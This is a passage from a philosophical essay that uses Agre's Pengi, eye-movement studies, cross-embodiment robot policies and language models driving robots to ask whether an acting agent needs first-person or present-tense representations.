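Pengi plays Pengo, a video game in which the player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes and bees. When the penguin or a bee kicks a cube, the cube slides and kills any creature it hits. Bees can also sting. They tend to fly towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan to get behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee usually fails.

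Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, compares Pengi with a conventional planner. The planner would keep a model of the board with a name for each thing on it, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61. It would update the model as things moved, simulate possible actions to find a sequence that worked, and then carry it out. Pengi instead registers "entities" such as the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking and the-bee-I-am-attacking, each of which is whatever currently plays that part in the game. It also registers facts about them, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me. If Pengi attacks BEE-34 and then BEE-35, its circuits treat the two bees alike because they have no names or anything else to tell the bees apart.

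Pengi consists of a visual system and a central system. The central system is made of several hundred logic gates and has no stored program or memory, though it receives the visual system's outputs from the previous clock tick as well as the current one. The visual system offers about twenty operations, most of which use markers. A marker is a pointer to a place on the screen, and it moves with any object at that place. Pengi has six markers. Some operations move a marker to an object of a given type, and others test, for example, whether two marked objects are lined up. Agre and Chapman simulated the early stages of vision by letting the program read the game's own data.

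Suppose a bee is level with an ice cube and to the right of it, and the penguin is below the cube and to its left. Pengi attacks as follows:

1. On the first tick of the game, an operation that finds objects by type puts marker 0 on the penguin, where it stays.
2. Marker 2 keeps jumping between moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer to the penguin than the bee under marker 1, marker 1 moves to the closer bee. The bee under marker 1 is the one that Pengi attacks or runs away from.
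3. Marker 3 jumps between nearby ice cubes. A cube will do as a missile if there is free space between it and the bee, if it isn't already moving, and if the bee isn't both closer to it than the penguin is and heading towards it.
4. The visual system reports the direction from the penguin to the cube and from the cube to the bee. Since the penguin isn't level with the cube, the gates send the command "up". Once it is level, they send "right".
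5. When the penguin is next to the cube, the gates send "kick".

Pengi doesn't record which of these steps comes next. On every tick, the gates produce a command from what the markers show at that moment, so if the bee flies out of line, Pengi stops attacking it. If a second bee interrupts the attack, Pengi can deal with that bee and then finish attacking the first.

Pengi differs most clearly from a planner in its best trick, where it kicks one cube against another so that the first stops in line with a bee, then kicks that cube at the bee. A planner would make the second kick because it was the next step in its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube, a bee and the penguin are now in the right places. It would do the same if the cube had been there all along.

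Agre reports that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time. But he and Chapman had chosen the entities and wired the gates by hand, which took a detailed understanding of the game. Representing things by their roles also has drawbacks. Agre once used his coffee mug as a paperweight, and when he picked it up to drink, his newspaper started to blow away. He hadn't connected the mug's two roles, much as the shopper with the torn sack hadn't connected his own.

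### Looking as a way of pointing

Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) argue in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition* that people use their eyes much as Pengi uses its markers. Their example comes from computer memory. A game program could store the weight, speed and stripes of every bee, and keep a separate cell called "the-bee-chasing-me" that contains only the address of one bee's data. When another bee takes the lead, the program changes the address in that cell without copying any of the bee's data. The cell is a pointer variable, and putting an address in it is called binding the variable.

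Ballard and colleagues propose that looking directly at something binds a variable for about a third of a second. Whatever the brain does next, such as identifying a colour or guiding a hand, applies to the thing the eyes are on, so the brain doesn't have to store a description of where that thing is. They call this a "do-it-where-I'm-looking" strategy.

To test the theory, they asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks as quickly as possible by moving blocks on a computer screen with a mouse. The screen showed the model to copy, a supply of blocks, and a workspace for the copy. In Pelz's version, described in *Visual Representations*, people handled real blocks on a board 110 cm wide, with eight blocks in the model and twelve in the supply.

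Someone who memorised the pattern two blocks at a time would need to look at the model only four times. Some people looked as many as 18 times. The commonest sequence for all seven subjects was to look at the model, pick up a block, look at the model again, and put the block down. While the eyes made the first visit to the model, the hand was already moving towards the supply. Ballard and colleagues think that the first look was to get the block's colour and the second was to get its position. The sequences differ in how long they take and how much they require people to remember:

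| Sequence | Seconds per block | What the person must remember from earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Model, pick up, model, put down | 3.0 | Nothing |
| Pick up, model, put down | 2.5 | Colour |
| Model, pick up, put down | 2.0 | Position |
| Pick up, put down | 1.5 | Colour and position |

People who had been told to hurry mostly chose the slowest method, apparently to avoid remembering things. When the experimenters moved the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, which made looking harder, people looked at the model 1.0 times per block instead of 1.3. When all the blocks were one colour, they looked 0.7 times per block and copied whole groups of blocks without looking back.

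*Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997), a reply to Ballard and colleagues, suggests that the repeated looks may only show that the task was unfamiliar. But people looked about half as often when the blocks were all one colour, and that task was no more familiar, which counts against unfamiliarity as a full explanation. Familiarity probably does have some effect. Luo and Franchak (2022) studied the trade-off between moving and memorising, and they list earlier training, time limits and the consequences of mistakes among the things that later studies have linked to this trade-off.

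In another experiment, the computer changed the colour of a block in the model while the subject's eyes were moving towards it. Subjects looked at the model for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual if they hadn't yet picked up a block, but about 129 milliseconds longer if they were holding one of the old colour. Most didn't notice the change, but looked at a neighbouring block of the colour they were holding and put their block in the matching place. There were only three subjects, so the exact times are uncertain, but the results suggest that people remembered a colour only while they needed it.

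### Learning where to look

Pengi didn't have to learn which things to mark. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, tried to get a program to learn this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to reward. The program manipulated coloured blocks in a simulation. It had two markers and received 20 bits of information, mostly about the marked blocks, such as their colour and how many blocks were on top of them.

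Two situations may look identical to such a program but require different actions, a problem Whitehead and Ballard call perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only what is in front of it and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it.

Whitehead and Ballard show why aliasing does more harm than causing an occasional wrong guess. Imagine a row of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal to the right of position 6. The program can move left or right, and reaching the goal earns 5,000 points. The best policy is always to move right. Now suppose that positions 2 and 5 look the same to the program, so that it learns one value for both. Suppose also that a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, and that the program starts out with the best policy. Each position's value is then nine-tenths of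 the value of the next position, and the shared value is the average of what follows from 2 and from 5:

- value of position 6: V₆ = 5,000
- value of position 4, which leads to position 5: V₄ = 0.9 V₂,₅
- value of position 3, which leads to position 4: V₃ = 0.9 V₄ = 0.81 V₂,₅
- shared value: V₂,₅ = ½ (0.9 V₃ + 0.9 V₆) = ½ (0.729 V₂,₅ + 4,500) ≈ 3,541

This makes V₄ about 3,186. At position 3, the program can move right to position 4 or left to position 2. Moving left now looks better, so it abandons the best policy and moves back to position 2. Whitehead and Ballard show that it will never stop switching between policies.

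One program looks around before each decision and uses a modified learning rule to suppress the effect of ambiguous situations. It learned to solve a simple block task, but the method only works on problems where every action has a fixed result. Another way to handle ambiguous situations is to give the program a short memory. Ballard and colleagues describe a simulated driver, built by Andrew McCallum, that learned to drive on a highway using between 2 and 14 remembered features.

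About a decade later, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, compared deictic learners with one that gave every block a name. Each had to uncover a green block and pick it up. They expected the deictic learners to do better, especially with more blocks, because the number of possible inputs was so much smaller:

| | Learner that names every block | Deictic learner with one focus |
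|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs, smaller task | About 10 billion | 512 |
| Possible inputs with one more block | About 3 trillion | 512 |
| Available actions | 5, then 6 | 12 |
| Actions in the best solution | 4 | 9 |

Instead, when the learners used neural networks, the deictic ones did worse on the smaller task and fell further behind when the researchers added a block. A different learning algorithm, which builds a decision tree, helped the deictic learners to improve faster at first, but they never learned the task as well as the naming learner had with neural networks. (With the decision tree, the naming learner made no progress at all.)

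The deictic learners struggled mainly because they easily lost track of where they were focused. Learning by trial and error requires some random actions, and a random action could move a learner's focus, so that "pick up" then applied to a different block. Memory wasn't enough to fix this. If a learner looks at the table, then focuses on something red, and now sees a red block, it can't work out from its history whether that block is still on top of the green one. When Finney and colleagues made "pick up" always take the top block of the stack, the deictic learners did about as well as the naming learner on the smaller task and slightly better on the larger one, but this change tailored the actions to the task.

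In a sense, the deictic learner lacked information about itself, since it couldn't observe where its own focus was. It needed something like "the focus is on the block above the green one", which is a fact about the focus and two blocks. A symbol for "I" would not have helped, because there was only one learner and it could not confuse itself with another, though an essentialist might see the case as evidence that an agent needs to represent its own position. Finney and colleagues suggested learning a model of the hidden parts of the situation, or using representations that can describe relations between objects in general, with deictic expressions kept for naming individual things.

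Later robotics research also describes things relative to a reference point, but that point is often not the agent. Some robot learners represent a possible grasp by an image centred on the place where the gripper would end up, so what they learn about one grasp still applies if the object or the camera moves. Others learn the effects of actions relative to a chosen object, so a rule learned with one crate also works for another. These systems generalise for the same reason as Pengi, which suggests that the benefit comes from leaving out irrelevant differences and that the agent is only one of several useful reference points.

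Language-model agents that operate a computer through screenshots also point to objects, by giving the coordinates to click. Unlike Pengi's markers, the coordinates don't follow the object. If a window moves between the screenshot and the click, the agent clicks whatever is now at that spot.

### Does the "I" belong to Pengi or to its designers?

According to Agre, Pengi does not play Pengo by means of first-person thoughts, even though names like "the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking" contain the word "I". He calls such names "only theorist's conveniences, not symbols in agents' heads". Each token in Pengi is only a wire that is on or off, and the names are hyphenated because the tokens have no internal structure. For example, nothing in the token for the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty shows that it is about the same cup as the token for the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach.

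Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that systems like Pengi can be understood as symbolic. If so, a wire in Pengi may be as much a symbol as the planner's BEE-34. Even then, no part of the wire corresponds to "I", though what the wire represents might still involve the agent.

An essentialist can say that Pengi's states have indexical content. Suppose two Pengis play on two machines, and in each the wire for the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me is on. One Pengi's bee is running away and the other's isn't, so the same state is accurate in one machine and inaccurate in the other. Lewis's pairs of a world and an individual describe this well, since the state fits ⟨w, i⟩ just when the bee that i is attacking in w is running away from i. *Action-Related Representations* (Seuchter 2020) takes a position of this kind. It holds that the representation of action is essentially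 egocentric, and links the essential indexical to deictic representations and to the implicit representation of the agent.

This is a reasonable description of Pengi, but it makes first-person content very easy to have. If two identical thermometers both read 20 degrees and only one of their rooms is at 20 degrees, only one reading is correct, so a reading is relative to its thermometer in the same way. Few people would conclude that a thermometer has a belief about itself. Essentialists need a further reason to count Pengi's state as first-personal, and the best available reason is that the state guides action. Their opponents can accept that it guides action and still deny that anything in it refers to the agent.

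On Millikan's view, Pengi needs no sign for anything that never varies, just as a bee's dance needs no sign for the hive. Pengi's design fits this view well. Agre points out that the "I" in the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking is really the penguin, so a more accurate name would be the-ice-cube-which-the-penguin-I-am-controlling-is-kicking. The longer name refers to both a penguin and a player. Pengi has a marker for the penguin, whose position on the screen keeps changing, but nothing in the machine stands for the player, which is always Pengi.

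Cappelen and Dever would probably say that Pengi represents only the bee and the cube, that the designers built in the rest, and that anyone who credits Pengi with more commits the overrepresentation fallacy. *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001) describes a mechanism that could support this reading for people. It argues that vision needs a direct connection to things, like the one that the words "this" and "that" provide, which can pick out an object without describing or classifying it. A marker on a bee is such a connection, and it doesn't involve the player.

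But Pengi represents more than "only the bee and the cube", because its gates also use the direction from marker 0 to marker 3, which is a relation between the penguin and the cube. This doesn't make the representation first-personal, because it treats the penguin as one more object on the screen and gives the direction as up, down, left or right on the board. In this respect Pengi is closer to Cappelen and Dever's robot Robbie, with its map and its label "R", than Pengi's hyphenated names suggest. However, marker 0 has a special role, because the circuits that choose a direction always start from it.

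To test which reading is right, one could replace the bee under attack with an identical bee at the same place and move the marker to it. If Pengi's state were about the original bee, it would now be about a different one. But Pengi would not detect the exchange, and nothing would make it act differently. This suggests that the useful content is the bee's role, not its identity. When the model changed, the people copying blocks behaved similarly, matching the colour in their hand to another block instead of insisting on the original. So the reading on which only a particular object is represented seems too narrow for both Pengi and them. A role can still be impersonal, though, such as "the bee in line with the cube".

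A better test of whether Pengi represents itself would be to add a second penguin that someone else controls. Pengi's first operation looks for an object of the penguin type, so marker 0 could land on either one. The next check tests only whether marker 0 is on a penguin, so Pengi would never correct a mistake. If the marker landed on the wrong penguin, Pengi would choose moves that suited that penguin and send them to its own.

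In that game, the information Pengi lacks would be useful to it. Its designers could make it push the joystick to the left, see which penguin moves left, and put marker 0 on that one. The marker's function would then be to follow the penguin that Pengi controls, and it could fail to do so, so there would be good reason to call it a self-representation. Millikan would expect a sign to become necessary here, because which penguin Pengi controls can now vary. An essentialist could describe the discovery as "that one is me". Cappelen and Dever could describe it as "that is the penguin that the joystick moves", which is all the added circuit would have to detect.

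## One robot policy controlling many bodies

Pengi's joystick always moved the same penguin, so Pengi's designers never had to give the program a way to find out what it controlled. A robot's policy is the function, usually a trained network, that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Engineers used to train a new policy for nearly every robot, but they can no longer assume that a policy will always control the same body. A cross-embodiment policy is a single network that drives robots with different bodies. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many kinds of robot in 2023, and a year later one network, CrossFormer, could control robots for manipulation, navigation, walking and flight.

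An essentialist might expect a policy that controls many bodies to need a very basic first-person belief about which body it has. Whether it needs one depends on how information about the body influences its movements, which engineers have arranged in several ways.

### One output, two arms

Robots differ in how many joints they have, where their cameras sit and what units their motors expect. Even two very similar robots can cause trouble. Imagine two arms that move flat above a table, each with a shoulder and an elbow. A cup stands 40 cm in front of each shoulder and 40 cm to its left. If the shoulder turns by an angle a and the elbow bends by b, an arm with an upper arm of length L₁ and a forearm of length L₂ puts its hand at:

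- distance forward = L₁ cos a + L₂ cos (a + b)
- distance left = L₁ sin a + L₂ sin (a + b)

The policy outputs the vector (0°, 90°), which points the upper arm straight ahead and bends the elbow to a right angle.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm and forearm | 40 cm and 40 cm | 60 cm and 20 cm |
| Where (0°, 90°) puts the hand | 40 cm forward, 40 cm left | 60 cm forward, 20 cm left |
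| Angles that put the hand at the cup | (0°, 90°) | (25.5°, 109.5°) |
| Where the elbow is then | 40 cm forward, 0 cm left | 54 cm forward, 26 cm left |

Arm A reaches the cup, and arm B misses it by 28 cm. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) gives a general argument that better processing inside a shared network can't fix this. If the network reduces a view of a human hand near an object and a view of a robot hand near it to the same internal state, a single output stage has to produce the same movement for both, which is wrong whenever the two hands ought to move differently. So the network's input, the weights that process the input, or the machinery that carries out the output has to vary with the body.

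### Designs that supply the body from outside

CrossFormer shares most of its network across all robots, but each type of body has its own output layer, which the engineers' code selects. From the same shared state, arm A's layer could produce (0°, 90°) and arm B's could produce (25.5°, 109.5°). The shared part doesn't have to represent which arm it is driving, because the code determines that by selecting the layer, much as a harness determines which machine a command runs on. The shared part may still infer the arm from the camera images.

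Other designs use the same weights for every robot. The policy outputs a target for the hand, such as "40 cm forward, 40 cm left", and each robot's own controller works out the joint angles. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) compared several kinds of output in a simulated pick-and-place task. The researchers trained every policy on 1,000 demonstrations by a UR5 industrial arm, then replaced it with a Fanuc arm. Their own policy, which uses information about the robot's geometry, kept a high success rate, while policies with other kinds of output failed completely. After 50 demonstrations on the Fanuc, the policy that output hand positions had recovered, and the one that output joint angles was doing worst.

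Robots can also share language as an output. *LAP* (Zha, 2026) describes a network that expresses its movements in ordinary words, so that its outputs resemble the text its underlying model was trained on. Without any adjustment, the network succeeded more than half the time on several robots that were new to it, about twice as often as the best earlier policies.

A target for the hand doesn't specify where the rest of the arm goes. In the example, a bottle standing 54 cm forward and 26 cm to the left would be safe from arm A, but arm B would hit it with its elbow. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) uses a program to prevent such collisions while the policy is still generating a movement. At each stage, the program converts the draft movement into joint angles for the robot in use and adjusts it to avoid collisions, without retraining the network. *UMI-on-Air* (2025) similarly feeds back information from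 a controller built for the particular robot. In both systems, a program uses information about a robot arm to keep the elbow off the bottle, so the policy need not represent the arm at all.

*Cloak* (2026) even removes information about the body from the policy's input. That input normally includes a wrist-camera view of the robot's own gripper, so a different gripper would make the picture unfamiliar. The system uses the robot's geometry to work out which parts of the image show the gripper, and masks them. The policy can then transfer to other grippers because its input doesn't show which one is attached. This challenges the view that controlling a body requires representing which body it is. However, the system as a whole still uses that information, because the program that computes the mask needs the gripper's shape.

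### Labels and descriptions

An engineer can also include information about the robot's body in the network's input. X-VLA, one of the systems covered by the survey *Physical AI* (2026), has a learned prompt for each source of training data. The prompt is a set of numbers that is adjusted during training and supplied with the ordinary input. According to the survey, such prompts capture differences between bodies but don't specify the bodies' limits, so nobody can use them to check whether a movement is feasible, and a new robot needs fresh data.

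Google DeepMind's robot models also need data from a new body. These vision-language-action models take images and an instruction in words and produce movements. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents the model of that name as more dexterous and reliable than its predecessors. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controls machines from tabletop arms to full humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Google DeepMind (2026) also released a version that runs on the robot itself and adapts to completely new bodies with a few hours of data. That is very little data, but it means the model doesn't adapt to an unfamiliar body simply by controlling it.

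With a learned prompt, the network does have to use information about which body it is controlling. If someone attached arm A's prompt to arm B, the hand would land 28 cm from the cup. This mistake resembles giving a coding agent the wrong process number, except that the policy doesn't have to connect "your" with itself. The prompt doesn't specify whose body it describes, and the policy doesn't need that information because only one robot receives its output.

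Instead of a learned prompt, the input can include a description of the limbs. *H-Zero* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, explains that older controllers worked "without explicit awareness of the robot's configuration" because each was trained for one robot, whose configuration never changed. Engineers who want one policy for many humanoids have to add numbers that describe the joints and the rigid parts. Millikan's account of the bee dance would lead us to expect this. The length or weight of a limb varies from robot to robot, but its owner doesn't, and the description has no term for the owner.

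Some robot navigation policies take the robot's footprint and speed limits as input, while others take no description of the robot. According to *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026), the second kind produces the same type of output for every robot, such as waypoints, and each robot's low-level controller carries it out. The planner is then "unaware of each robot's dynamics", and the information about the robot is in the controller.

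### Finding out what the body does

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a walking policy without giving it a label or description of the robot's body. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied the joints, masses and control settings far more than is usual. At each step, the policy can use a record of the robot's states and its own commands over up to the last 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. The record carries over after a fall, so a failed attempt can improve the next one.

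They then tested the policy in simulation on ten real robot designs it had never controlled, with 1,000 randomised settings for each. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average progress towards a random goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, was the hardest.

| Policy | What it gets about the body | Average score | Score on TRON1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | Nothing | 0.96 | 0.87 |
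| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Similar network with a short memory | A description of its joints and limbs | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of network (a GRU) | Nothing | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | Nothing, but it has only ever had this body | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The policy that had the description could remember only 64 steps, a little over a second, so it differed from LocoFormer in memory as well, and the comparison can't show whether experience is better than a description. On the two Unitree humanoids, that policy scored 0.94, nearly as much as LocoFormer. The experiment does show that a policy with no description can do very well on an unfamiliar body if it remembers enough of what happened when it moved.

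Liu and colleagues also changed the bodies of real robots. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. When they disabled the wheels of a rolling robot, the policy switched to walking, and it went back to rolling when the wheels worked again. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before larger swings of the thighs got it moving. The policy had not been trained on three-legged robots or on robots with missing lower legs.

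Across 4,096 runs with four kinds of humanoid, the activity of one layer of the network looked much the same for all four in the first second, but by five seconds it had separated by body into distinct clusters. Liu and colleagues describe these clusters as internal models of each body. They may be right, but robots that walk differently also send back different sensor readings, which would produce clusters whether or not the policy used them. One could test this by moving the activity from one cluster to another and seeing whether the robot began to walk as if it had the other body.

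### Estimating the body explicitly

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) separate finding out about the body from moving it. (Their robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2, which weighs 15.7 kg and has twelve motors.) One network takes the last 20 steps of readings and commands, about 0.4 seconds' worth, and estimates the range and strength of each joint and the weight of the trunk. Another network chooses the movement:

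- φ̂ₜ = f(hₜ), where hₜ is the recent record and φ̂ₜ is the estimate of the body
- aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, φ̂ₜ), where oₜ is the current reading and aₜ is the movement

They trained the estimator to predict the true values from 147 million steps of simulated walking by 36 versions of the robot. In simulation, the robot walked nearly as well with the estimate as with the true values. A policy that chose movements directly from the recent record, as LocoFormer does, generally did worse when the body was abnormal.

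The real-robot tests compared the system with the same walking policy given a fixed description of a normal Go2. The robot either had the three joints of its front right leg restricted or carried battery packs on its back.

| Change to the body | Successes with the fixed description | Successes with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints restricted to 10 percent of their range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
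| Leg joints restricted to 30 percent | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Ten trials per row are too few to prove much in most cases, but the totals are 5 out of 40 and 23 out of 40. When the researchers changed the body in the middle of a run, the estimate caught up in about 0.4 seconds, and the robot began to use its stiff front leg like a crutch.

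The fixed description amounts to a false belief about the body, and the robot fell because of it. This makes the experiment a better example of representation than the shared output layers, since the system can get something wrong and its mistake explains what it does. It can be wrong about the trunk's weight, for example, but not about whose trunk it is, because the estimate contains nothing about that.

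### Self-location or ordinary estimation

An essentialist can make a good case that such a policy finds out about itself. Its evidence is a record of its own commands and their results, and in normal operation that record can't include another robot's movements. This is like feeling from the inside that one's legs are crossed, whereas the fixed description was like testimony, and it was out of date. The estimate also guides the robot's movements directly, without the policy first having to work out whose body it describes. Prosser calls representations that work this way first-person redundant.

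But engineers also use the same method to estimate things other than the robot itself. Li, Ai and colleagues point out that earlier systems inferred the properties of objects, the shape of the ground and its friction from recent interaction. A robot that detects a slippery floor this way has not located itself. The method also doesn't require a boundary between the robot's body and everything else. A battery pack on the robot's back could count as part of the robot or as cargo, but the estimator has one number for the weight of the trunk, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

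Crossing two robots' connections would help distinguish between these descriptions. Suppose LocoFormer's commands go to robot 1 while its readings come from robot 2. Its commands would seem to have no effect, as they did when the researchers disabled the wheels, and it would presumably respond as if its body were badly damaged. It was trained only on records in which commands and readings belong to the same robot, so nothing in its training would have taught it to detect that the readings come from another robot. A person in this position might eventually suspect that they were watching the wrong body.

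LocoFormer estimates the properties of the body it controls, not which of several bodies that is, and this counts in favour of treating it as ordinary estimation. The same estimate can be right for one robot and wrong for another, but a thermometer reading can also be right in one room and wrong in another. Self-location in a more demanding sense would be involved if the policy also had a list of the robots in the building, showing that unit 3 has a stiff front leg. An estimate of its own joints would then be evidence that it was driving unit 3, which it could not have learned from a complete list alone. Even so, the conclusion could be "these commands go to unit 3", with no "I" in it.

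If the agent is the trained network, the body must be a machine it operates, but if the agent is the robot with the network running inside it, the estimate is about part of the agent. None of the experiments favours either view, since the policy would behave the same way under both. Its training rewards also include penalties meant to prevent damage to the hardware, so even protecting its joints doesn't show that it treats them as its own.

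In Torre's example, Susan has a wireless link to David's body but doesn't know it, and she never uses it. A policy on an unfamiliar robot also has no information about what it is connected to, but it moves at once because its network outputs a command 50 times a second. It then learns from the results, rather like the babies in Cappelen and Dever's reply to Torre, who flail about until something works. This supports Cappelen and Dever's view that an agent can begin to use an ability without believing that it has it.

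Susan also has a body of her own, which she already knows how to use, and her link to David runs only one way. If she could feel David's limbs, and all her intentions went to his muscles and none to her own, it would be hard to say why his body was not hers for the purposes of action. The walking policy is in roughly that position. If Susan could instead control both bodies, she would have to keep track of which one each intention was for, and a label would help her do that.

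### Language models that drive robots

Language models are more like Susan, because they can answer a request with advice instead of a movement. They have also become very good at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that they now hold the top two places in its index of robot policies, ahead of every dedicated design. Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with impressive results after five attempts.

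Anthropic found that a language model's skill depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that already handled movement. Newer models have done well with much less help. Le Fil Robotique's *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a coding agent that gets a terminal connected to ROS 2, the robot's software interface, along with its documentation and a few basic tools. The agent sees by reading files and moves the robot by writing programs. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, it succeeded in 99.0 percent of attempts on one benchmark and 87.0 percent on another, without task-specific training. For this agent, the robot is an external system it reaches through a terminal, like the nginx server in the earlier example.

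Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models, working inside coding-agent harnesses, on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in different rooms and could keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes, each in a fresh run that started from a copy of those files. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

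A model could carry what it learned in practice about how this body responds into the scored episodes only through those files. LocoFormer also learns from its failures, but that knowledge lasts only as long as its own memory of them. A language model can write "the right hand needs to start 3 cm higher", and a run that has never moved the robot can use the note. The note works without "my" because every run drives the same kind of robot. If someone copied the file to a run that drove a different humanoid, the note would be false, even if it said "my right hand".

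A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, gives results from another simulated test in which the researchers removed parts of the model's information one at a time:

- Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.
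- Without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact, the model might try one hand position after another.
- Without a record of what it had done, the model put blocks into a box in two of four layouts, instead of all four. In both failures it had picked up the block, and then it kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

Much the same kinds of information help walking policies. A description of the gripper is useful, but the model also needs feedback on what its commands did. The samples are small, especially the four layouts, and losing that feedback mostly made the tasks take longer.

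A written list of possible movements may be a poor substitute for seeing their results. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model steered the robot from camera images, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 percent for a conventional control system. When it had to choose from a text list of ready-made movements, which is close to a written action inventory, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on the easier test. Torre would say that Susan needs to learn that she can make David roll. This result suggests that to make him roll somewhere in particular, she would also need to watch what he did when she tried.

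*Robot-Use Agents* calls controlling a robot this way puppeteering, which fits the view that the model's knowledge is about a machine. The essay also mentions long delays between commands, because the models are slow and the internet adds more delay. Cappelen and Dever would allow that practice can turn using a tool into a basic action, as it does for a driver correcting a skid. A language model that has to stop and write a program each time the robot slips is still far from that kind of skill, whether or not its notes call the hand "mine".

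## Whether an agent must know what time it is now

A robot's walking policy sends a command 50 times a second, and each command takes effect when it reaches the motors, so the policy never has to work out when to act. A person who plans to do something later does have to work out when to do it. The professor in John Perry's example knew that the department meeting started at noon, but he stayed in his office until he realised that it was noon.

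Most philosophers have treated the professor's case like the story of the torn sack, with a time in place of a person. But an agent's wiring, which can often replace a belief about "I", is less help with "now". François's intentions are connected to his own legs for as long as he lives, so he can duck without working out whose legs they are. Nothing connects the professor's intention to noon in this way, and an engineer can't fix an agent at one time as she can bolt a gripper in one place. The professor has the same legs at eleven and at one, and noon's arrival has no effect on him unless he, or something attached to him, registers it.

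Herman closed the door for Nora's sake without thinking about himself, but he may still have needed a belief about what was happening now. The philosopher Peter Ludlow, quoted in Morgan's *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023), points out that Herman believes Nora is in danger *now*. If he believed only that she was in danger at 3.15, he would have no reason to reach for the door until he thought it was 3.15.

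### Morgan's contrast between "I" and "now"

Daniel Morgan argues that action needs present-tense beliefs even if it doesn't need first-person ones. Morgan (2019), in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, keeps the first of Bermúdez's three premises and rewrites the other two, putting the time of the action where Bermúdez had put the agent:

- An agent who has every belief and desire in an explanation with no present-tense part still won't act if she believes that now is not the time it refers to.
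- For any such explanation, an agent could have all the beliefs and desires in it and believe that now is not that time.

Morgan thinks Bermúdez's own version leaves the question about "I" open. Herman's reasons don't refer to Herman, and "I" may express a name like Millikan's @RM. The temporal counterpart of Herman would be someone whose desire doesn't refer to the present. But if at three o'clock I want to go to a meeting at four, that desire won't get me to a meeting at three. If I want to go to a meeting at some time or other, I still have to go at a particular time, and the desire doesn't settle which.

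The first premise is too strong here, as it was in Bermúdez's argument. It rules out an explanation if anyone could have the same beliefs and desires and not act. Cappelen and Dever's remedy was to assume normal conditions, under which people know who they are. But people are often wrong about the time even under normal conditions, and they need some evidence to know that it is noon. Assuming normal conditions therefore does much less to defend explanations that leave out "now".

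In the later paper, Morgan argues that action doesn't need first-person belief, a question the earlier paper left open. The argument relies on two questions that we can ask about any intentional action, "Why them?" and "Why then?" In an example from the philosopher Ofra Magidor, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she feels in her pocket for a banknote. She donated when others didn't because the intention was hers, and one person's intention can't be expressed in another person's action. Morgan says that even if I took control of your unconscious body and used it to shoot the president, the killing would be my action and not yours. So who acts on an intention depends on whose intention it is, whether or not the intention refers to that person.

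Suppose that Morgan does a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03. He may have intended to do it since breakfast, so having the intention at 12.03 doesn't explain why he exercised then. Something in the content of the intention has to explain the timing. An intention to exercise at some time or other doesn't, and an intention to exercise at 12.03 does only if he also knows that it is 12.03.

Someone could object that people choose an agent whenever they decide whether to do a job themselves or ask somebody else. Morgan replies that a person who delegates still acts, by asking. Ofra never has to choose whether her own intentions will lead to her own actions.

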